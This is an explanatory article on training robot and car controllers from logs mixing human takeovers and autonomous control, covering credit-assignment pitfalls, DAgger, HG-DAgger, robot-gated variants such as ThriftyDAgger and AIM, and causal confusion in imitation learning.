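# Learning from mixed human and autonomous control: how takeovers contaminate training data

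## How human takeovers get mixed into training data

Learning from mixed control means training a robot, a car or another machine on records in which a learned controller and a human took turns steering it. Usually, the machine tries a task by itself while a person watches. When something goes wrong, or looks about to, the person takes over, gets the machine out of trouble and often hands control back. Engineers log all of this and train the next version of the controller on it.

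Such logs are valuable because they record both the controller's mistakes and how a human recovered from them. But a run that ended well because a person stepped in can look exactly like one the controller completed alone. Training on it may then reward the controller for the person's success, or teach it to repeat the mistake that made the rescue necessary. Contamination here means this mixing of human and machine behaviour, not the leakage of test questions into training data, which is also called contamination.

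### Policies, demonstrations and drift

The robot's learned controller, called a policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, joint angles and perhaps the force on the gripper, and outputs a motor command or a short sequence of commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that also reads an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf". A trajectory is the time-ordered record of observations and actions from one attempt.

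The most direct way to obtain a policy is to copy a person. In teleoperation a human steers the robot from a distance, for example by moving a small arm whose motions the robot's arm repeats, while the system records what the cameras saw and which commands the human gave. Behavioural cloning then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives the practical reasons for its popularity: nobody has to design a reward, and the robot does less risky exploring. In the notation of Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, training minimises

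$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, $a$ is the recorded action, $h$ is what the robot has observed so far and $g$ is the task. If the same situation occurs many times in the data with different actions, the loss is lowest when the policy picks each action as often as it appears there. The formula contains no judgement of whether an action was a good one. Everything in the data counts as an example to follow.

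Behavioural cloning is known to handle errors poorly, because human demonstrations mostly show the task going well and contain few situations in which the gripper is two centimetres off or the mug has tipped over. A policy that makes a small error can land in a situation that no demonstration covers, choose a bad action, and drift further. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy reaches by itself is called covariate shift. Even a policy with only a 1% chance of straying at each step will stray at least once in 63% of attempts that last 100 steps.

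One remedy is to collect human actions in the situations the policy brings about. An expert can supply the right action, as in DAgger, or take control, as in HG-DAgger. Both require running the policy while somebody watches it. Real attempts use up time and equipment, and a failure can break an object or leave the robot stuck. Automatic safeguards have not been good enough to replace the person watching. Gao and colleagues cite AutoRT, in which a language model proposes tasks for robots to practise. Its safety filter caught only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals. In the same system, human teleoperators succeeded in 82% of their attempts, and the learned policy RT-2 in fewer than 5%.

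So people stand by and take over, which most papers call an intervention. According to *TORL-VLA* (2026), which describes a robot system for delicate jobs such as handling eggs and closing latches, people usually intervene when the robot is about to fail, is stuck, or is pressing on something unsafely. How often they intervene changes as the policy improves. During data collection for *Recova* (2026), a robot system whose tasks include drawing mahjong tiles, humans took over in seven of eight tile-drawing episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. A dataset that pools such rounds contains very different mixtures of human and machine behaviour.

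### Value functions and the one-step update

The log can be used for reinforcement learning as well as copying. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward, often 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. Because the reward comes at the end of an attempt, a value function is used to score the hundreds of steps before it. The value function estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given situation or action. With a reward of 1 for completion, this estimate is close to a probability of success. The network that learns the value function is called the critic. In the standard arrangement, which *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes, the critic is separate from the policy, or actor, whose actions it evaluates.

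Critics commonly learn one step at a time. After a step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

and moves its estimate $V(s)$ a little way towards $y$. The discount $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.50 when the gripper is hovering over a mug and 0.80 one step later, when the gripper holds the mug. The step brought no reward, so with a discount of 0.99 the target for the first estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to the target, the first estimate rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from completed tasks to earlier steps. This is efficient because the learner never has to trace a whole attempt. But the formula has no term for who was in control, so value spreads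 backwards across a takeover just as it does across any other step.

### What one moment of the record holds

A mixed-control episode is an attempt in which both the policy and a human controlled the robot at some point. The table shows what a complete record of one moment could look like. In this invented example, a robot has lifted a mug, the mug has started to slip, and an operator has just taken over.

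| Field | Entry at this moment | Trouble if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera images, joint angles, gripper force; the mug is tilting | The action has no situation attached to it |
| Proposed action | Keep lifting | Nobody can check what the policy would have done |
| Executed action | Lower the arm, open the gripper | The next image has no recorded cause |
| Controller label | Human | The operator's correction counts as the policy's behaviour |
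| Reason for takeover | Grasp slipping | A correction looks the same as a precaution |
| Outcome of the attempt | Mug on the shelf, with help | The attempt counts as autonomous |

Gao and colleagues ask for nearly this list. In their example, a robot misses a mug, an operator corrects the motion by teleoperation, and a policy then resumes and finishes the job. They want the log to preserve all three stretches, together with what triggered the takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. They insist that the whole episode still be labelled as assisted, even though the policy was in control when the task was completed. When engineers later clean the data, Gao and colleagues want them to keep separate labels for the controller, the outcome, and whether the record is intact. This is because a dropped mug and a frozen camera can both produce an unsuccessful episode, but the learner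 can learn about behaviour only from the dropped mug.

Real systems store part of this. The replay memory of *TORL-VLA*, from which its critic learns, labels every step "policy" or "human". Per-step labels matter because the robot acts in short sequences of steps, and an operator can take over in the middle of one. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cuts its logs into segments, each an unbroken stretch under one controller, and draws training samples of 50 steps. A sample counts as human only if a human controlled at least 10 of them. Some such threshold is hard to avoid when a learner works with fixed lengths of data, so even a carefully labelled log loses a little precision when it is turned into training samples.

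Old logs often lack some of these fields. Researchers can try to reconstruct them, for instance by guessing from a sudden jerk in the motion that a human had grabbed the controls. A second October 2026 survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), sets a sensible minimum for such repairs, which is to flag missing measurements and note the source of inferred values.

### What gets confused

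If the entries are missing or the learning method ignores them, it is unclear who acted, who was responsible for the outcome, and why the human stepped in. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from their own practice, makes almost the same three distinctions. It recommends that every recorded step show who acted, why control changed, and which later outcomes may fairly count for or against the decision.

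A log can misrecord whose action it was in two ways. For example, at the moment of takeover, the policy may propose lifting the arm while the operator lowers it. If the log keeps only the proposed action, it pairs "lift" with an image of the arm going down, and a model trained on it to predict the consequences of actions will learn the wrong ones. If the log keeps only the executed action, without a label for who was in control, the action matches the motion, but behavioural cloning will treat the policy's mistakes and the operator's corrections as equally good examples.

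The outcome raises a different problem because it applies to the whole attempt, though not every action deserves credit for it. Luo and colleagues describe a grasp that starts to slip until a person completes the lift. If the learner credits the success to the entire trajectory, it can reinforce the action that needed correcting. The one-step update makes the same error, even though it doesn't explicitly credit the whole trajectory. Suppose the policy alone has almost no chance of recovering a slipping mug, so the true value of that situation is close to 0. The operator takes over, and because attempts under the operator's control nearly always succeed, the critic's estimate for the next situation is 0.95. The target for the slip is then 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94. Fang and colleagues point out that when an attempt fails despite a takeover, a learner that spreads the failure over every step also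 penalises the human's corrections.

The reason for a takeover also matters. An operator can take over to stop a mug from falling, to show the robot a better grip, or because a colleague has put a hand near the arm. The recorded motion might be the same in each case, with the arm backing away from the mug. That motion is worth copying as a demonstration of recovery, but as a precaution it is worth copying only when a hand is in the way. A policy that clones it without that context could learn to back away from mugs even when no hand is there. Gao and colleagues therefore treat protective withdrawals and demonstrations of recovery as different learning signals. Luo and colleagues add that a single takeover can end up counted as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of autonomy.

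### A hundred attempts

A constructed example shows how much these confusions can matter. A robot makes 100 attempts, of 100 steps each, to put a mug on a shelf. Every attempt reaches the same point, with the gripper next to the mug. In 60 attempts, the policy grips the mug by the handle and places it on the shelf. In the other 40, it pinches the rim, the mug starts to slip, and the policy would fail without help. In 30 of these, a human takes over 20 steps after the bad grasp and uses the last 30 steps to put the mug down, grip it by the handle and place it on the shelf. The remaining 10 attempts have no takeover and fail.

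The log shows 90 successes in 100 episodes, so the assisted success rate is 90%. The autonomous success rate is 60%. Of the 90 episodes logged as successes, 30 (one in three) contain an autonomous failure.

Reporting how much help the robot received may not reveal the gap. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, and pairs it with the success rate under intervention. The human in the example controlled 30 steps in each of 30 attempts, or 900 of 10,000 steps. A summary would report "90% success, 9% human control", and few readers would guess that the robot fails two times in five when left alone. In real logs too, the share of time under human control can differ from the share of attempts the policy does not complete. In one later *Recova* session, human control took up 11% of the robots' combined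 working time, while the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, or 71%.

The gap can be much larger than 30 points. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) compared ways of sharing control over a robot that steers instruments through blood vessels, in laboratory tests without patients. Fully autonomous navigation succeeded in 23% of runs. One assisted mode succeeded in only 38%, but the others succeeded in 92% to 97%. Operators who drove the robot directly, without AI help, succeeded in 95%. Most of the assisted results could therefore have come from almost any policy, good or bad, paired with a competent human.

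The proportions in the example are also close to what a real training run produces. Fang and colleagues collect 100 attempts per round and have an operator rescue about half of the failures. On one of their tasks, in which a robot opens a paper bag and puts a bottle inside, the starting policy succeeded 44% of the time. A round at that level would have about 56 failures and 28 rescues, and a log that did not separate the two kinds of success would show 72%. (Their method does separate them.)

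#### Cloning every success

A common method is to keep only the successful episodes and clone them. Filtering by outcome alone keeps 90 episodes. At the moment of the grasp, 60 of them show the robot taking the handle and 30 show it pinching the rim. A policy that fits these data well will pinch the rim a third of the time, only slightly less than the 40% before training. Keeping only the 60 unaided successes would have removed the rim grasp from the data.

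The arithmetic has an awkward consequence. Let $b$ be the share of bad grasps before training and $q$ the share of the resulting failures that the human rescues. After cloning every success, the share of bad grasps is

$$b' = \frac{q\,b}{(1-b) + q\,b}.$$

With $b = 0.4$ and $q = 0.75$, this gives the one-third just mentioned. With no rescues, it gives zero. With a perfect rescuer, $q = 1$, all 100 episodes count as successes, so filtering removes nothing and training leaves the share of rim grasps unchanged ($b' = b$). A success label is therefore weaker evidence about the policy when the human is more skilled. Repeating the procedure with the $q = 0.75$ rescuer would lower the share of rim grasps from 40% to 33%, 27% and then 22% over three rounds, assuming that the policy learns nothing else from the rescues.

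That assumption is too pessimistic. Each of the 30 rescued episodes also demonstrates how to deal with a slipping mug. The cloned policy might learn to make the mistake of pinching the rim, notice the slip and then correct it as the operator did. Its autonomous success rate could then be well above the 67% expected from the choice of grasp alone.

This is also why throwing out every rescued episode is a poor solution. The recovery segments contain behavior the policy lacks, while the 60 clean successes contain only what it can already do. Luo and colleagues observe that when robots clone only their own successes, each new trajectory teaches less as the data narrow towards what the policy can already produce. Ideally one would keep the human's 30 steps and drop only the policy's bad ones. A controller label makes most of this possible by marking the takeover at step 70, but it doesn't show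 where in the policy's segment the trouble began. Here the mistake happened at step 50, and the steps before it were fine.

#### Training a critic on the outcomes

If a critic learns from all 100 attempts, including failures, with each attempt's outcome as the score and no discount, it assigns taking the handle a value of 1, because that led to success 60 times out of 60. It assigns pinching the rim a value of 0.75, because that led to success 30 times out of 40. For the policy by itself, the correct values are 1 and 0. The critic also assigns the starting position 0.90, when the correct value for the policy is 0.60.

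| | Value learned from the log | Value without a human |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attempt | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Grasp by the handle | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grasp by the rim | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The critic still ranks the handle above the rim, so a policy trained against it would still move in the right direction. But the difference in value, which is the signal that training uses, has shrunk from 1 to 0.25. With a noisy critic and a few hundred attempts, that may be too small. The rim grasp could even score higher if it had a minor advantage, such as being faster when the reward favoured speed. With a perfect rescuer, the two grasps would have the same value, so training would not favour either.

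The figure of 0.75 correctly describes how often a rim grasp ends well when this particular operator is standing by, but it is wrong for a robot working without the operator. A team that tests its robot under the same supervision it used to collect the data could therefore miss the problem for a long time. This is a prediction from simple arithmetic, with a single decision and a single kind of mistake. Experiments are needed to measure how large the bias becomes on a real robot, with a neural network for a critic and operators who step in at different moments.

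#### Reading the autonomous rate from a labelled log

Controller labels let an analyst count the 60 attempts that no human touched. The example also assumed that the 30 rescued attempts would have failed without help, but a real log cannot show this, because the takeover prevented anyone from finding out. Operators step in early when the object is fragile or when they do not trust the robot. From the labels alone, the autonomous success rate could be anywhere from 60%, if every takeover was necessary, to 90%, if none was.

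The recorded reasons for the takeovers narrow this range. If the operators marked 10 of the 30 takeovers as precautions with no sign of a failing grasp, and the other 20 attempts would have failed without help, the rate is between 60% and 70%. Narrowing it further requires letting the robot continue in situations like those ten to see whether it drops the mug.

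## HG-DAgger: learning to drive from a human who takes the wheel

The crudest way to handle a log that contains both human and policy actions is to train only on the human's. HG-DAgger, a 2018 method for teaching cars to drive, does this, and robotics teams still use it in 2026. It descends from DAgger, which has the human and the policy share control even more closely but never trains the learner on the policy's actions as if they were the human's.

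### DAgger: shared control, expert labels

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to deal with covariate shift. The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and behavioural cloning on these demonstrations produces a first policy.
2. The expert and the policy then run the system together. At every step, a weighted coin toss picks whose action to execute, the expert's with probability $\beta$ and the policy's otherwise.
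3. The expert gives the right action for every state the run visited, including those in which the policy was in control.
4. These pairs of state and action join the old data, and the next policy trains on all of it.
5. The next round uses a smaller $\beta$. After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

Suppose the policy steers left on a straight road. If the coin toss favours the policy, the car goes left, and the next camera image shows the verge. But the training set records "straight" for the moment the policy steered, because that is what the expert would have done. The policy's action affects which states appear in the data, but is never a training target. DAgger therefore doesn't need a record of who was in control, because every action label comes from the expert even though control is mixed.

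Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. In each round, a human supplied the correct joystick position for about 1,000 images, or one lap. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps all looked alike and contained no recoveries. The DAgger policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program acted as the expert, the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get out of that position.

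The coin toss is optional: the simplest version gives the policy full control after the first round, and it often works best. In Super Mario, however, halving $\beta$ each round did slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's occasional help, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place.

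### The error bounds

DAgger is also known for its mathematical guarantee. Let a task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ remaining steps. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the worst possible result anyway. For DAgger, some policy in the sequence satisfies

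$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all $N$ rounds, and the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover from any wrong action at a cost of 5, the main term is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5, instead of 100.

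The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. Beside a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the learner must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property from a strongly convex loss, a condition that holds for a regularised linear controller but generally not for a deep network.

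Finally, $\epsilon_N$ has to be small, so the policy must be able to imitate the expert even in the unusual states it reaches. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where it can't. A simulated object must reach a target with a linear policy, and in one part of the space the object becomes four times as heavy. Ordinary demonstrations work because the expert never enters that region. DAgger's early policies do enter it, so training has to fit one linear rule to two different kinds of motion, and it fails to converge.

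The gap between the two bounds is also smaller than it looks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss given earlier can also achieve linear growth in $T$, provided that the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, and the set of learnable policies contains the expert. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can beat it for a given number of expert trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counted labelled states and proved that, by this measure, interaction does better whenever the expert can easily recover from mistakes. The condition that the set of learnable policies contains the expert is a strong one for driving, since a person at the wheel sees and hears much that the car's policy does not receive.

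### Labelling without control

In DAgger, the expert has to label the correct action without driving the car. A planning program can do this perfectly, but people find it hard.

Laskey and colleagues measured how hard it is for people to label a robot's actions after the fact. Ten Berkeley students each trained two policies for a robot arm that had to push one object away from a cluster. For the first, the student steered the arm through 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For the second, which used DAgger-style labels, the student gave 20 demonstrations, then watched videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with the labels about 40%.

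Part of the gap may come from the states, since a bad policy reaches states where the right action is complicated. But the labels were poor too. Five of the students later steered the arm through new demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling tool, which they could not do reliably. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

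Labelling live with a real wheel is also difficult because people steer by feedback. They turn the wheel a little, feel the car respond, and adjust. If the policy has control throughout, the driver's movements have no effect. If control switches at random between the driver and the policy, the car responds to the driver only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a pilot who overcorrects an aircraft until it oscillates. If the driver oversteers to compensate, the policy learns to oversteer too.

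### Human-gated control

HG stands for human-gated. Kelly and colleagues replace the coin toss with the driver's judgement. The policy drives until the human sees it entering an unsafe situation. The human then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and hands over again. Write $g(x_t) = 1$ when the human is in control in state $x_t$, and $o_t$ for what the policy observes in that state. The new data from one round are

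$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1\},$$

where $\pi_H(x_t)$ is the human's action. These pairs join the original demonstrations, and the next policy trains on everything so far. Nothing the policy did while driving becomes a label. In terms of the record described earlier, HG-DAgger uses the controller label as a filter and keeps only the recovery segments.

The method also produces a warning threshold. The policy is an ensemble of several neural networks that learn the same task and each propose a steering angle and a speed. Their proposals tend to differ more where training data are scarce. Kelly and colleagues call this disagreement "doubt" and compute it from the variances of the proposed actions. The system logs the doubt each time the human takes over. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these entries, so with 40 takeovers it would be the average of the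 final ten. The late entries matter most because they come from policies close to the finished one.

An average is a slightly odd threshold for an alarm. Some of those ten takeovers must have happened at or below the average doubt, so the alarm would not have gone off in some situations that worried the driver.

### The driving experiments

The test road has two lanes in one direction, with a parked car about every 30 metres in a random lane. The policy receives its own car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It has to weave between the parked cars without hitting anything or leaving the road. All three methods began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human labels. Each then added about 2,000 labels per round for five rounds. DAgger's $\beta$ started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 each round.

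In simulation on eight fixed obstacle layouts, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that as $\beta$ fell, the driver had control less often and gave worse labels.

The HG-DAgger paper tested the doubt threshold by starting the simulated car close to obstacles, with doubt below the threshold in some runs and above it in others.

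| Start of the run | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

So despite its crude definition, the threshold separated safer from riskier situations quite well.

The real-world trial used an MG sport utility vehicle, with the road and the parked cars simulated. A safety driver sat at the controls while a second person, who could see the simulated obstacles, drove with an extra wheel and pedals. The second person took control from the policy by turning that wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Over five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. The distribution of steering angles under HG-DAgger was 21% closer to the human's than the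 distribution under DAgger was.

These numbers are small. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about one kilometre. A policy that leaves the road once per kilometre on average would still complete a given kilometre without leaving it 37% of the time, so zero against one is almost no evidence of a difference. Zero against six is stronger evidence. Kelly and colleagues treat the vehicle results only as a sign that the method deserves further testing.

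### What the filter removes, and what goes with it

In the example of the hundred mug attempts, HG-DAgger would keep the 900 steps under human control and drop the other 9,100. The policy would not be trained to copy any of the 30 rim grasps in the rescued attempts. It also would not get credit for the operator's successes, because this kind of training doesn't use outcomes. The filter completely prevents both confusions, as long as the controller label is right.

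The filter does not account for why the human took over. If the operator backed the arm away because a colleague's hand was near, the motion passes the filter like any other correction. The filter also discards useful information, including everything the human watched and chose not to interrupt. Sixty attempts in which the policy placed the mug correctly while a human stood ready to intervene contribute nothing. Not intervening is weak evidence of approval, and other methods use it as a learning signal or give the autonomous steps a reduced weight. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in a 2026 garment-folding contest that kept the autonomous steps at low weight, faded out the last five seconds before each takeover, and gave the corrections the highest weight.

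HG-DAgger has to get its examples of normal, competent behaviour from the original demonstrations. This is why *MoE-DAgger* (2026), a related method, always retrains on the demonstrations and corrections together.

The discarded steps also show what trouble looks like just before a human steps in. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trained two detectors to recognise when a robot needs help. One learned from states during human corrections, which are the only new states HG-DAgger keeps, and it fired in none of 10 autonomous runs. The other learned from the pre-takeover segments and fired in all 10, though it caught only 17 of 36 takeovers in held-out data from one task. A robot in trouble by itself is in the kind of state that comes before a takeover, and the scene already looks different by the time the human has the controls. HG-DAgger keeps only one number from the pre-takeover segment,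 the doubt at the moment the human steps in.

#### States the human never allowed

If a cautious driver always takes the wheel half a metre from the edge of the road, the data contain no recoveries that begin any closer. Once the policy drives alone, nobody takes over at that point. The policy may have learned the early recovery so well that it never gets closer to the edge, and the method relies on this. If it does get closer, it has the same problem as a cloned policy in a state its demonstrations don't cover.

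The DAgger bound doesn't apply to HG-DAgger. The bound requires every visited state to be labelled and the expert's average share of control to shrink towards zero over the rounds, so that the visited states are increasingly those the policy reaches on its own. HG-DAgger labels only the states in which the human has taken over, and the human's share of control shrinks only if the human finds fewer reasons to step in.

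#### Late and abrupt corrections

In the mug example, the bad grasp happens at step 50 and the takeover at step 70. HG-DAgger doesn't train the policy to copy the grasp, but it doesn't correct it either, because there is no human action for step 50. The policy could keep pinching the rim as often as before, even as it gets very good at rescuing the mug. With DAgger, a human would have been asked to give the right action for step 50. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly spot and react to danger.

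Several 2026 systems start the correction earlier. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which uses human-gated DAgger to train a robot hand, stores the last five seconds of motion. When the operator sees trouble, the robot returns to an earlier point that the operator chooses, and the correction starts there. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) lets the policy fail first. A person then marks the first step that led to the failure, and the expert continues from that state. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) gives the operator a preview in extended reality so that they can correct the robot before it makes an error.

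*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which presents a VLA for desktop tasks, also rewinds the robot, but it trains on the policy's replaced segment, which HG-DAgger leaves out of training. The operator's new segment becomes a positive example and the replaced segment a negative one. At run time, the system computes both a positive and a negative prediction and steers away from the negative one. This method plugged in an Ethernet cable in 70% of 30 trials. It beat HG-DAgger trained on the same episodes after every round of data collection, and it also beat a method that learns a value function from outcomes, which reached 60%. The second difference is only three trials, but it suggests that the policy's mistakes are worth keeping if they are labeled correctly.

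A takeover can also make the robot jerk, because the operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's at that moment. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation* blends the policy's command with the operator's over two seconds, but records the operator's command as the label instead of the blend. *Meituan-Robotics-0* trains on sequences of 50 actions, so it cuts the log at every takeover to keep any sequence from starting with the policy's actions and ending with the human's.

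### When the robot asks for help

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch the whole time, which becomes impractical when one person supervises several robots. In robot-gated methods, the system calls the human according to a built-in rule.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the system asks a human for help in two kinds of state. In novel states, an ensemble's proposed actions vary widely, which is similar to how HG-DAgger measures doubt. In risky states, which may be familiar, a critic estimates that the policy is unlikely to complete the task. A typical example is a ring wedged against the side of a peg. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about that share of the states visited so far exceeds each one. Control returns to the policy once its proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated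 risk is low.

The critic has to estimate what the policy would achieve alone, though much of its data comes from human control. In the one-step update, Hoque and colleagues therefore value the next state using the critic's estimate for the action the *policy* would take there, whatever the human did. This removes the most direct way for a rescue to count as the policy's success, but it requires the critic to extrapolate to actions that nobody executed.

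Their main experiment had a simulated robot thread a ring over a peg. Afterwards they tested each policy with and without human help.

| Method | Autonomous success | Assisted success | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | not tested | none |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 44 |

The assisted column shows no difference between two policies that are 16 points apart without assistance. ThriftyDAgger also collected about twice as many human actions per episode (last column), because it interrupted the human less often (0.9 times per episode against 1.5) but kept them for longer. Its advantage may therefore come from better-chosen states or from more labels. On a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs, where the amounts of human action were similar, ThriftyDAgger succeeded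 in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which is better.

The case for robot-gating is clearer when human attention is scarce. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. They averaged 9.2 completed tasks with ThriftyDAgger while also playing a memory game, and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch all three robots throughout.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that novelty is a poor measure of danger. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front swerved suddenly and a takeover was needed, but the ensemble showed no unusual disagreement. In another, the ensemble requested help on a curve the policy could already handle. Their method, AIM, learns a score for how likely a human is to step in. In states where a human has acted, training pushes the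 score for the human's action to −1, and the score for the policy's action to +1 if it differs noticeably from the human's. A one-step update spreads high scores to earlier moments, so AIM can request help before the mistake. Without that update, success on the driving task fell from 82% to 57%.

With a budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM reached that 82%, against 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The budget counts every step the expert watches. For HG-DAgger, that meant 2,000 steps of driving in total, of which about 900 produced labels. With AIM, the policy drove about 5,800 steps by itself and the expert drove another 1,900, all of which produced labels. The result shows that AIM gets more out of an expert's time, but not whether a person picks worse moments to take over. The expert was also a neural network that took over by a fixed rule, without a human's delays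 or lapses of attention.

### Who decides, and what the data then represent

Each method collects a different sample of states, even with the same robot and the same task.

| Method | Who or what triggers human control | States that receive labels | What a missing label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A coin toss | All visited states | Does not occur |
| HG-DAgger | A person watching | From visible trouble to recovery | The watcher saw no need to act, or missed it |
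| ThriftyDAgger | Estimated novelty or risk | Unfamiliar or unpromising states | The estimates were low; perhaps nobody looked |
| AIM | Predicted disagreement with a human | States where the policy seems to deviate | The model predicted agreement; perhaps nobody looked |

When a human acts as the gate, the data over-represents situations that look dangerous to that person, so a nervous operator and a relaxed one would produce different datasets from the same policy. Mistakes that look harmless, such as a grasp that is slightly off but holds for now, rarely enter the data. A gate based on novelty can instead overlook a mistake that the policy makes confidently and often. AIM's rule covers such mistakes in states where a human has already acted, but it has to generalise from those states to others.

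The last column matters for anyone who wants to reuse the autonomous part of a log. An hour without takeovers under HG-DAgger means that somebody watched for an hour and saw nothing worth correcting, but under ThriftyDAgger or AIM it may mean only that the system never requested help. A learning method that treats the absence of a takeover as approval would be much less justified with the second kind of log, and the controller labels alone would not distinguish the two.

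### HG-DAgger in 2025 and 2026

HG-DAgger is still widely used, both for comparison and as a component of larger systems. Cai and colleagues and *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* use it as a baseline. So does *SteerUMI* (2026), which collects corrections with a hand-held device instead of a robot and treats HG-DAgger as the conventional real-robot approach. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) includes three ways to train on corrected attempts at folding boxes and hanging jackets. One uses HG-DAgger's takeover-only filter, and another keeps the policy's steps.

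*Meituan-Robotics-0*, a current version of HG-DAgger, keeps the human gate and the filter but drops the ensemble and its doubt threshold, and it uses a correction only if the episode ended in success. Two VLAs trained on 400 successful demonstrations of folding a garment never finished within the two-minute limit. After training that added human corrections from another 400 episodes, both could, although some of that gain may come from having more data of any kind.

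## Causal confusion: copying a sign of the expert's action instead of its cause

HG-DAgger's filter determines which actions the policy learns to copy, but not what it learns to base them on. After thirty recoveries from a slipping mug, a robot might learn to lower its arm when the mug tilts, or when something else appears that happened to accompany every correction. Both rules fit the recordings, but only the first works when nobody is there to help.

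Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it. The standard account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Its experiments use ordinary demonstrations without takeovers, but takeovers add more signals that a policy can rely on in this way.

### The brake light

Suppose two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning from a camera inside a car. One is trained on images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

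Suppose the camera records 50,000 frames, the driver brakes 100 times for 50 frames each, and the brake light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if and only if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which makes 200 errors, or 0.4% of all frames. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off when the drive begins and comes on only after the car brakes.

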